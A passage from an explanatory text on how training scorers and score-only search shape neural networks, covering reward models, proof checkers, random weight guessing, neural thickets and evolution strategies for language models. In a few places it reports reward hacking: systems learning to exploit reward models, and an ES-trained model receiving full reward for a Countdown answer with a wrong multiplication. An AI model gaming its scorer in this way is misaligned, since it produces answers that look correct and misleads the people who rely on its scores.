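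The chess networks' extra strength doesn't come from a better score. If a model imitates its source perfectly, lowering the temperature at all worsens its log loss.

A better argument is that a perfect score at predicting human text may require abilities that no author has. Someone can easily multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. Predicting the primes from the product is much harder, and for large enough numbers nobody knows a practical way to do it. A perfect predictor would have to do it, and would also have to predict the results of experiments that the writers learned by running them. But the system would show these abilities only where human text happens to contain such answers, so if asked for a cure that nobody has found, it would write what a person would write.

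### Overlap with a reference

Many language tasks have more specific goals than sounding like the source. Researchers long evaluated translations and image captions with scorers that compare a system's text with one or more reference texts written by people. BLEU, a metric for translation, counts how many of the system's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference, and penalizes texts that are too short. CIDEr is a similar metric for captions, but it gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the collection, since a common phrase like "a man in a" reveals little about a particular picture.

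Word overlap with a reference caption measures wording, so it can score a wrong caption above an accurate one. If the reference is "a dog runs along the beach", the wrong caption "a dog runs along the sofa" shares five of its six words and four of its five pairs of neighbouring words. "The puppy is sprinting by the sea", which may be accurate, shares only "the" and no pairs. This happens less often when each image has several references.

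*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) trained a captioner directly on CIDEr, a metric researchers used to compare captioners. Until then, captioners had usually been trained with log loss instead. CIDEr gives one number for a finished caption and has no useful gradient, so the researchers used reinforcement learning. For each image, the network writes one caption by sampling words from its predicted probabilities and another by always taking the most probable word. Training makes the words of the sampled caption more likely if it gets a higher CIDEr score than the other caption, and less likely if it gets a lower one.

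The method raised the best CIDEr score on COCO, a standard captioning test, from 104.9 to 114.7. (CIDEr scores can exceed 100.) Training on a metric can therefore improve that metric considerably, but because CIDEr was both the training target and the test, the result doesn't show that people liked the new captions better. Researchers kept using the method. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) still trains on CIDEr, on the grounds that it agrees with human judgement better than other captioning metrics do.

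### Reward models

When there is no reference answer, developers can use a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a judge would prefer. It gives each answer a score, r. In the usual method, the predicted chance that the judge prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so if A scores 2 higher than B, the chance is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the judges' recorded choices as likely as possible, after which the network can score new answers without a judge.

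The judge can be a model instead of a person. To score the helpfulness of R1's answers, DeepSeek trained a reward model on pairs of answers that an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had compared. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because order can bias the judge. DeepSeek averaged the results and dropped pairs without a clear winner. It also kept preferred and rejected answers at similar lengths so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to give longer answers higher scores. This left 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek trained a second reward model, for safety, on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe.

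A reward model can score almost anything people can ask for, but its score predicts a judgement, and both the prediction and the judgement can be wrong. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, longer training on the preference score risked reward hacking, so DeepSeek used that score only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage.

### Checking answers by rule

A verifier can score an answer without a judge. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program checks whether the system's final answer matches it. For a programming problem, a computer runs the submitted code on a set of tests. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of R1, using only rewards of this kind and an equally weighted reward for following the required answer format. The company avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that systems learn to exploit them.

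At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million graded answers over 10,400 steps. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When it answered each question many times and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7 per cent. Nobody scored the reasoning, yet the model's answers grew longer and came to include checks of earlier steps. The search started from a model already pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which included a lot of mathematics and code.

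R1's later training gives unusually direct evidence that a search improves what its scorer measures. In the final stage, which added the reward models, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well answers please a judge, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its accuracy on AIME rose only from 78.1 to 79.8 per cent. Its score on ArenaHard, a similar test to AlpacaEval, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, but DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect the preferences, so some of that gain may come from familiarity with the test.

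A check on the final answer can't distinguish good reasoning from a lucky guess. A program may pass its tests and still fail on inputs they don't cover, or the tests themselves may be faulty. Proof checkers are much stricter. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics as computer code, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results.

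Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) used this kind of scorer in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. They combined a language model with Lean and resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. They also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes the basic loop, in which the model writes proof steps, Lean checks them, and Lean's error messages go into the next attempt. A version with only this loop also proved all nine Erdős results, though it cost more on the hardest ones. This method searches over proofs rather than over systems, and the error messages give the model more information than a score alone would.

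The most striking case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November. It is 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof the next day, using several independently written checkers. That largely answers the worry that a bug in one checker let a mistake through.

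Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Lean can't confirm that this claim correctly states the famous problem. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean's library already contained an agreed statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and that two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

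Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, released in September, doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, but readers can't rely on the Lean check to verify what the paper says.

### Coverage, exactness and cost

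| Scorer | What it can grade | What a top score establishes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on labels | Images, for a fixed list of classes | Agreement with the labels, errors included | People to label the images |
| Log loss | Any text | Close imitation of the source | Collecting text; one pass of the model over it |
| Overlap with references | Translations, captions and similar tasks | Wording close to the references | People to write the references |
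| Reward model | Almost any answer | High predicted approval | Collecting comparisons; running a large network on every answer |
| Answer check or software tests | Problems with known answers; programs | The right final answer, or code that passes the tests | Preparing problems and tests; running the code |
| Proof checker | Mathematics written in a formal language | A proof of the claim as written | Stating the claim formally; checking the proof |

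The scorers that cover the most tasks are among the least exact, and the most exact, the proof checker, covers only formal mathematics. Running time doesn't follow the same order. Comparing two numbers takes almost no time, but running a large piece of software through its tests may take long enough to hold up training. DeepSeek says this is why it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where R1 improved little on its predecessor.

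*DeepSeek-R1* gives writing as its example of a task for which a dependable scorer is hard to build. Essays have no single right answer to compare with, no program can check whether an essay is good, and a system trained with a reward model based on people's preferences can learn to produce whatever else that model scores highly. DeepSeek therefore had people write or correct examples, trained the system to imitate them, and limited reinforcement learning on such tasks to a few hundred steps. Personal advice, policy analysis and explanations for beginners are hard to score for the same reasons, and for some work even experts can't reliably say which of two answers is better.

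Lean also doesn't measure whether a mathematical proof helps people understand why the theorem is true, which a proof should do. Alpöge said he didn't publish a version of his proof for people to read because it would have been unreadable. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem, but noted that no human yet fully understands the solution.

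## What random guessing of weights finds, and what it costs

The simplest way to search for a high score is to guess. In *guess and check*, a program draws all of a network's weights at random, tests the network on the training examples, and repeats with new weights until a network gets every example right. Since random guessing doesn't use earlier scores, any quality the result has must come from the design of the network and the training examples.

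### The expected number of draws

Let p be the chance that one draw succeeds, and E the expected number of draws. The program makes one draw, and with probability 1 − p it fails and has to start again, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E. This gives E = 1/p. An unlucky search can take much longer. After 1/p draws there is a 37 per cent chance of having found nothing, and a 99 per cent chance of success takes about 4.6/p draws.

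Suppose someone labels 32 pictures by tossing a coin. If a model with randomly guessed weights also labels them at random, it matches all 32 labels with probability 1/2^32, so the search needs about 4.3 billion guesses. At a million guesses a second, that takes a little over an hour. With 600 pictures and ten possible labels each, the probability falls to 1/10^600 and the search needs about 10^600 guesses, more than any computer could make.

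Real networks can do far better than this on real pictures. Suppose the 32 pictures are 16 handwritten zeros and 16 sevens, and that sorting them by how dark they are in the middle puts all the zeros first. A simple rule could split the sorted pictures at one of 33 places, including the two ends, and call one side "seven", with both the place and the side chosen at random. One of these 66 equally likely rules labels every picture correctly, so the search needs about 66 draws instead of 4.3 billion.

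Networks can draw much more complicated boundaries than a single cut, but they too tend to give similar answers to similar pictures, such as pictures of the same digit. This isn't always an advantage. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, point out that random networks can do worse than coin tosses on a few examples, because they may tend to give every picture the same label.

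The cutting rule fails completely on some other labels. If zeros and sevens alternated along the line, no single cut would separate them and the search would never end. Gains on some lists of labels are exactly balanced by losses on others, because each rule produces one list of 32 answers. The probabilities of all 2^32 possible lists therefore add up to 1, and their average is 1/2^32 however the rules are drawn.

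### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved a more general result of this kind in 1997, the *no-free-lunch theorem*. It assumes a finite list of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, with every way of assigning scores to candidates equally likely. Under these assumptions, all search methods that use only scores and never test a candidate twice have the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. On average, none of them finds a high score sooner than any other.

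With three candidates, A, B and C, and scores of 0 or 1, there are eight possible scorers. A search that tests A and then B finds a 1 under six of them. A search that tests A and then uses its score to choose between B and C also finds a 1 under six. Knowing A's score doesn't help, because the scorers that remain possible give each untested candidate a 0 as often as a 1. For the same reason, a method that moves towards low scores finds high scores as fast, averaged over all possible scorers, as a method that moves towards high ones.

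This doesn't make search hopeless in a large space, as it would if real scorers were like a random pick from all possible ones. Almost all possible scorers are patternless lists of numbers, and fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list itself. A scorer that developers can use has to fit on a computer, as a program and some test data, although it assigns a score to every one of the 2^496,000,000 settings of a 31-million-weight network. Its description is therefore vastly shorter than the full list of scores, so an average over all possible scorers is almost no guide to it.

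But a scorer with a short description can still be hard to search. A program that returns 1 for the right password and 0 for anything else is very short, and no search that sees only its scores can do better than trying passwords one by one. The theorem doesn't establish how much the patterns in real scorers help a search, so finding out takes experiments.

### Whether guessed networks work on new inputs

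Networks trained by gradient descent usually do well on new inputs of the same kind, even when they have enough weights to memorise the training data. A common explanation is that *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which is gradient descent on a few examples at a time, favours those of the many weight settings fitting the data that also work on new inputs.

The *volume hypothesis* offers a different explanation. Under this hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that work on new inputs fill far more of the space of possible weights than those that fail, so almost any method of fitting the data will end up with a good one. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* after training networks with several methods that don't use gradients, including guess and check. With small training sets, these methods reached accuracy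 on new inputs comparable to SGD's.

Peleg and Hein found a flaw in that comparison. They collected 2,000 small image networks by guess and check and 2,000 by SGD. All of them correctly labelled the same 16 images of zeros and sevens from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When SGD started from weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiments, its networks labelled 83.6 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 82.8 per cent for the guessed networks. When SGD started from weights scaled in the usual way, its networks labelled 96.3 per cent correctly.

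The large starting weights had made SGD stop too early. They produce large outputs, so once a network gets every training label right, its measured error is already tiny and the gradient almost vanishes. SGD then leaves the boundary between the two classes close to some examples. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the outputs without changing which output is larger.

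Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had already found. Those networks had perfect training scores, yet SGD improved almost all of them on new images. Some of SGD's advantage may therefore come from its measure of error, which keeps falling as a network separates the classes more widely, whereas guess and check uses only whether each answer is right or wrong.

These experiments used at most 32 training examples, because the computation needed for guessing grows exponentially with the number of examples. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated what guessing would find with up to 600 examples and ten classes. They used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm moves from network to network by flipping a few weights at a time.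 Each time it visits a combination of training and test accuracy, it adds a penalty that makes later moves to that combination less likely. Eventually it visits all the combinations about equally often, and the accumulated penalties show how common each combination is among all possible networks. Each run with 600 examples took between 304 and 645 hours.

The table shows Pakman and colleagues' results for the smallest of their three network designs. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothes. Gradient descent here uses all the training examples at every step.

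| Images | Training examples | Typical random network that fits them | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap narrowed in most cases as the training set grew, but for a deeper network on MNIST it widened from 8.3 points with 300 examples to 12.6 with 600. Gradient descent was ahead by at least 5.4 points in every test. The narrowing is also less clear in the ratio of errors. With 30 MNIST examples, the random network in the table made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

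Even so, a random network that gets 75 per cent of new digits right has learned a great deal from its 600 examples, since chance would give 10 per cent. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the network's design matters more as data accumulate. They cite work by Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets and found that typical networks that fit the training data often did as well as or better than networks trained by SGD.

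Nobody can safely extrapolate these results to large models, because studies disagree about the effects of width and depth. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, guessed networks got no better with width and got worse with depth. Pakman and colleagues found that width helped and depth had mixed effects. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved that for matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a network, guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth.

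### Simplicity bias

The leading explanation for the success of guessed networks is *simplicity bias*. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and simple functions have far more settings than complicated ones. For example, if the weights leading out of a neuron are zero, the weights leading into it can have any value without changing the function. If a function requires only 20 bits of the weights to have particular values, and the other bits make no difference, a random draw produces it with probability 1/2^20, about one in a million, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. A function that requires 1,000 bits turns up on average once in 2^1000 draws.

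This also explains how guess and check can avoid memorisers. Suppose the 20-bit function is the right one and the 400 training examples are drawn independently. The chance that a network that is wrong on more than 5 per cent of inputs gets all 400 right is at most 0.95^400, or about one in 800 million. The search takes about a million draws on average to reach the right function, so the chance that it stops at such a bad network first is at most about 0.13 per cent. The number of examples needed depends on the function's 20 bits, whereas the guarantee for exhaustive search depended on all the bits in the network.

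Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result of this kind for ordinary networks with continuous weights. If a small network of width w and depth d explains the data, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples will, with high probability, be wrong on at most a fraction of new inputs of the order of

wdWD/n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Take a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10. The product wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The proof shows that the small network fits inside the large one in so many ways that its copies outnumber the bad networks that fit the data. A similar bound holds when some of the training labels are wrong. Madhow and Wang add that nobody could feasibly run this way of learning.

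Experiments also support simplicity bias. Pakman and colleagues cite a study by Mingard and colleagues in which the probability of drawing a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. Networks changed in a way that weakened this bias did worse on new inputs. Pakman and colleagues consider simplicity bias the more basic explanation because whether a region of weight space "generalises well" depends on the test, while the functions that random weights tend to produce depend only on the network and how its weights are drawn.

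### Drawing a language model at random

Telling zeros from sevens may take a fairly simple function. Predicting text takes much more information, so finding the weights by random guessing takes many more attempts. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied Pythia 31M, a very small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated that the chance of drawing it, or a close copy, from the random distribution that sets a network's weights before training is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. They compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

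A close copy here is a network whose predictions differ from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Scherlis and Belrose started from the trained weights, moved in a random direction, and recorded how far they could go before the predictions differed by more than that. They repeated this in many directions to estimate the size of the region of close copies. The estimate tends to be too small, because most of the volume lies along a few unusually long directions that random sampling mostly misses. They reduced the problem by sampling promising directions more often, but they don't know how accurate the result is.

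The estimate is even smaller than 1 in 10^150,000,000, the chance of hitting one exact setting of 31 million 16-bit weights if all settings are equally likely. It can be smaller because the starting distribution makes large weights very rare, and training has presumably produced many weights that this distribution would hardly ever generate. The tendency to underestimate may also explain some of the difference.

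More importantly, the estimate covers only the neighbourhood of one trained network, while guess and check would accept any network that predicts text equally well. Some of these are the same network with its neurons in a different order. Counting them makes little difference, because a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10^2,568 orderings, which would take only a few thousand off an exponent of 360 million. Others may work differently or lie in distant regions of the space, and nobody knows how many there are. The chance of drawing a language model as good as Pythia 31M is therefore higher than the estimate, by an unknown factor.

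Scherlis and Belrose also found that the region shrank during training, as expected if the model was acquiring more information. In a separate test, they trained an image network to do well on its training data and badly on other images. Its region was smaller than that of a normally trained network, which agrees with the volume hypothesis. They still think the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training amounts to a fair random draw from the settings that fit, is probably false for real networks.

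### Guessing near a pretrained model

Random guesses are far more likely to succeed if they start from a model that gradient training has already made capable. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) add random noise to all the weights of a pretrained language model and repeat this N times, starting from the original weights each time. They score each of the N altered models on a small set of questions and keep the best K. For a new question, each of the K models gives an answer, and the method returns the most common one. In a typical run, N is 5,000 and K is 50. With 200 scoring questions, this means grading a million answers, which is a lot of work but far less than 10^360,000,000 draws would take.

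Gan and Isola call the weight settings around a large pretrained model a thicket because so many of them are better at some task. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, a greater share of random changes improved accuracy as model size increased, and for some tasks most changes did. The altered models were specialists, and those that gained most on one task tended to get worse at others.

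The method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning for the same amount of training computation. The comparison favoured the random method, though, because its answers came from a vote among 50 models, while the other methods usually had one attempt. Voting improved the other methods as well. Gan and Isola also raised the accuracy of a model that answers questions about images from 56.6 to 69.0 per cent by altering only its language part.

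Pretraining was essential. When Gan and Isola applied the same procedure to networks that had not been pretrained, accuracy stayed near zero at every size they tried. They reproduced the same dependence on pretraining in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. After the network was trained on many types of curve, random changes to its weights produced many plausible continuations, some of them close to a given test line. Without training, small changes had almost no effect on the predictions.

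Part of the improvement in language models was only in the format of their answers. Gan and Isola broke down the gains of a model with 3 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. On 19.0 per cent of the questions, the original model had found the right number but written it in a form that the scorer rejected. On another 12.3 per cent, the original answer was wrong and the new one was right.

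Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, later ran a smaller version of the search on 18 models. They tried 300 random changes per model, kept the 20 that scored highest on a selection set, and tested those on held-out questions. On GSM8K, at least one of the 20 beat the original model for 12 of the 18 models. On average only a fifth of the 20 did, so most of the apparent improvements disappeared on new questions.

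Gröger and colleagues also searched for nine specific behaviours, such as answering in a given language. The search was more likely to succeed when a behaviour survived larger changes to weights trained to produce it. The success rate was zero in the quarter of cases where the behaviour was easiest to disrupt, and 17 per cent in the quarter where it was hardest. Their explanation is that a random change works when it happens to switch on something the model can already do.

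Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, obtained most of the gain without changing any weights. At each step, a language model assigns a number to every token in its vocabulary and chooses the token with the highest number. For each altered version of the model, they drew one random number per token in the vocabulary and added it to the model's number for that token at every step, so the version consistently favoured some tokens over others. They then selected the best versions and took a vote, as Gan and Isola had done. They also tried voting without selection, using 50 answers sampled from the original model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights.

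| Task | Original model | Voting alone | Output noise, 1,000 versions | Weight noise, 5,000 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | 66.6 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.4 | 91.9 | 89.8 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 81.3 | 80.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 49.8 | 52.5 | 48.3 |

With only 1,000 versions, weight noise scored 74.7 per cent on MATH-500, less than voting alone. With 5,000 versions for each kind of noise, Dufour and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each kind did better on three of the other six. Selection was more useful for weaker models, because a vote among mostly wrong answers is often wrong. On a chemistry task, some of the gain came from picking the most common answer category more often, which requires no knowledge of chemistry.

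Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, and they don't rule out that small changes to a larger model's weights could produce useful specialists. But adding fixed numbers to a model's outputs can't teach it arithmetic, so where output noise does as well as weight noise, the pretrained model already had the ability from gradient training.

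## Training language models from scores alone

Guess and check gets no information from the networks it rejects, whereas *evolution strategies* (ES) use every score to move the weights towards random perturbations that scored well. In 2025, ES worked on language models with billions of weights, although the mathematics of score-only search gives good reasons to expect it to fail.

### One step of the algorithm

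Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES to adjust all the weights of pretrained language models. Each step of their program goes like this:

1. Make N copies of the current weights θ and add random noise σε to each copy. The noise ε has one entry per weight, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number σ sets the size of the changes.
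2. Run each perturbed model on the training questions and record its score R.
3. Subtract the average score of the N models from each R and divide by their standard deviation. The result, Z, is positive for a model that did better than average.
4. Replace θ with θ + (α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_N ε_N), where α is the step size.

The program then discards the perturbed models and starts again from the new weights. It stores the noise only as a seed, from which a random number generator can reproduce it.

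Suppose a network has two weights. Near the current setting, the score rises by 4 for each unit added to the first weight and falls by 2 for each unit added to the second, so the gradient is (4, −2). The program doesn't have access to this gradient, but it can try four perturbations with σ = 0.1.

| Noise ε | Change to the weights | Change in score | Change in score × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.05) | +0.3 | (0.3, 0.15) |
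| (−0.5, 1) | (−0.05, 0.1) | −0.4 | (0.2, −0.4) |
| (0.5, −1.5) | (0.05, −0.15) | +0.5 | (0.25, −0.75) |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | −0.4 | (0.4, 0) |

The average of the last column is (0.2875, −0.25), and dividing by σ gives (2.875, −2.5). That is about 14 degrees away from the true gradient. Each score mixes the effects of both weights, but the influence of the other weight tends to cancel out over many perturbations. (Dividing the scores by their standard deviation would change the length of the estimate and leave its direction alone.)

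The method also works when the score has no useful gradient. A tiny change to a model's weights almost never turns a wrong answer into a right one, so the gradient of a pass/fail score is zero nearly everywhere. But the share of perturbed models that pass changes smoothly as the centre of the cloud, θ, moves. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) show that for a score f and noise ε scaled by σ, the average of ε f(θ + σε)/σ over all possible noise is exactly the gradient of the cloud's average score. They also prove that this average update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights d grows, if the score is smooth near θ and σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. A perturbation of d weights has a length of about σ√d, so the condition on σ makes that length shrink to zero.

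### The price of dimension

A real program averages over a limited number of perturbations, and with many weights the result is mostly noise. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the exact error for a score that is linear near the current weights. Their program tries each perturbation with both signs, ε and −ε, and uses half the difference in score, so N perturbations cost 2N evaluations. The average squared error of the estimate, as a multiple of the squared length of the gradient g, is then

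(d + 1)/N.

To derive the formula, we start with one perturbation, which gives the estimate (ε·g)ε. This estimate equals g on average. If we choose the axes so that g points along the first one, the squared length of the estimate is |g|² times ε₁²(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_d²). For a standard bell curve, ε₁⁴ averages 3 and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1, for a total of d + 2. Subtracting 1 for the squared length of the average leaves d + 1, and averaging over N independent perturbations divides this by N. With two weights and four perturbations, the formula gives 0.75. The draws in the table were lucky, with a squared relative error of 0.08.

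For a billion weights and a million perturbations, the squared relative error is about 1,000, so the noise in the estimate is about 32 times as long as the gradient. The estimate points about 88 degrees away from the true gradient and takes two million evaluations to produce. If the scorer is differentiable, a training program can calculate the exact gradient with roughly the computation needed for a few evaluations.

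### Lower bounds for any score-only method

No method that uses only scores can avoid this work on every problem. Duchi and colleagues proved a lower bound for convex problems in 2015, and *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (Xia and Yuan, 2026) proves bounds for smooth problems that need not be convex. The table compares these bounds with what gradient methods need, leaving out constants.

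| Problem | Target | Score-only methods | Gradient methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, scored on random samples of data | Within ε of the best value | d/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Smooth but not convex, scored on random samples | A slope of at most ε | d/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Smooth but not convex, scored exactly | A slope of at most ε | d/ε² | 1/ε² |

For non-convex problems, the target is only a nearly flat point, because finding the best point is intractable in general. Even with this easier target, score-only methods need d times as many evaluations in every row.

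Mathematicians already knew that a search needs more queries when there are more weights or when the result must be more accurate. They didn't know that the two effects multiply, since a search might find the useful directions once and then reuse them. Xia and Yuan rule this out with a function built as a chain of stages. Each stage hides a new direction, which the search must find before it can make progress on later stages. Their bound covers searches that choose queries at random, adapt to earlier results and score many candidates on the same data. It assumes that only a limited improvement is possible from the starting point, and that d is large compared with 1/ε². Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found the same multiplication for searches confined to a ball, even when the ball is guaranteed to contain a flat spot, in *Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean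 Balls*.

Noise can greatly increase the number of evaluations needed. If every score has its own independent random error, that number grows with d², where d is the number of weights, according to Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization*. This holds even for very smooth, bowl-shaped functions, which are among the easiest to optimise. The worst-case error hardly falls until the number of evaluations reaches the order of d², which is around 10^18 for a billion weights.

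Zhang, Wu and colleagues report that an AI system did nearly all the research for both of their papers, and that they don't plan to submit either to a journal. But Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues prove the same d² bound in *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026). They also show that stricter smoothness assumptions lower the power of d to between 3/2 and 5/3, and that the evaluations can run in parallel, in about as many rounds as a fast gradient method needs steps. Given enough computers, the score-only search might therefore take no longer than the gradient method, although the evaluations would cost far more.

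Developers can avoid much of the random error in scores when a computer does the grading. Qiu and colleagues make each perturbed model always choose its most probable next token, so it gets the same score if it answers the same questions again.

### What a pass or a fail can reveal

Another limit applies however the score depends on the weights. A pass/fail score has two possible values, so n evaluations can produce at most 2^n different sequences of results. A search that makes no random choices gives one answer for each sequence, so if there are 2^k equally likely targets, its chance of naming the right one is at most 2^(n−k). It needs at least k evaluations to be certain. Random choices don't help, because making them amounts to picking at random among searches that each obey the limit.

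Blind guessing takes 2^k draws on average. For 32 pictures labelled by coin tosses, that was about 4.3 billion guesses when the scorer reported only whether all the labels were right. If the search can get a pass or fail for one picture at a time, the minimum is 32 evaluations, and that is enough. A search is this efficient only when a pass and a fail are about equally likely at each evaluation. The password scorer almost always returns a fail, so each evaluation provides very little information.

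A random draw has an estimated 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of producing a close copy of Pythia 31M. Singling out that copy is as hard as finding one of 2^1,200,000,000 equally likely targets. A pass/fail evaluation gives at most one bit of information, so the search needs at least about 1.2 billion of them, or 75 million evaluations if each score carries 16 bits. A large computer could run that many, so information alone doesn't rule out training a small language model from scores, although it does rule out doing so with only a few thousand evaluations.

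### Thirty perturbations and an arithmetic puzzle

Qiu and colleagues tested ES on Countdown puzzles, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 (100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950). They used 200 questions for training and 2,000 different ones for testing. Training ran for 500 steps, with only 30 perturbations per step and the same σ and α for every model. They compared ES with GRPO and with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that usually trains an extra network to predict rewards. Each method used the same total number of graded answers.

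| Model (billions of weights) | Before training | PPO | GRPO, 30 answers per question | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 (1.5) | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 (3) | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7) | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2 (1) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2 (3) | 3.2% | 35.3% | 38.8% | 51.6% |
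| Llama-3.1 (8) | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models, and in most cases it matched reinforcement learning's final accuracy with less than a fifth of the evaluations. Qiu and colleagues did tune the reinforcement learning methods, trying four combinations of settings for each model and keeping the best. But they also found these methods very sensitive to their settings, so trying more than four combinations might narrow the gap.

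A model's accuracy on Countdown can also rise a long way without new knowledge, as it did when Dufour and colleagues took a vote among another model's answers. The scorer checks only the final equation and the format. In one answer, a model trained for 400 steps with ES tries several combinations, gives 49 × 41 as 2,029 instead of 2,009, and still receives the full reward because it ends with a correct equation.

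The results don't contradict the lower bounds, because reinforcement learning doesn't have the exact gradient of this score either. It has to estimate what to change from the scores of finished answers, and it explores by picking tokens at random. An answer of several hundred tokens contains several hundred random choices, and it is hard to tell from a single score which of them helped. In ES, one random draw of the noise determines the whole answer. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this makes their updates steadier than those of reinforcement learning, but they say there is no direct evidence yet.

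### Why so few perturbations can be enough

In the comparison with reinforcement learning, the accuracy of the model with 7 billion weights more than doubled, which is puzzling because its gradient estimates should have been very inaccurate. With 30 perturbations per step, the error formula gives a squared relative error of more than 200 million. Even if the gradient had stayed the same for all 500 steps, an estimate from all 15,000 perturbations would have had a cosine similarity of about 0.0015 with the true gradient.

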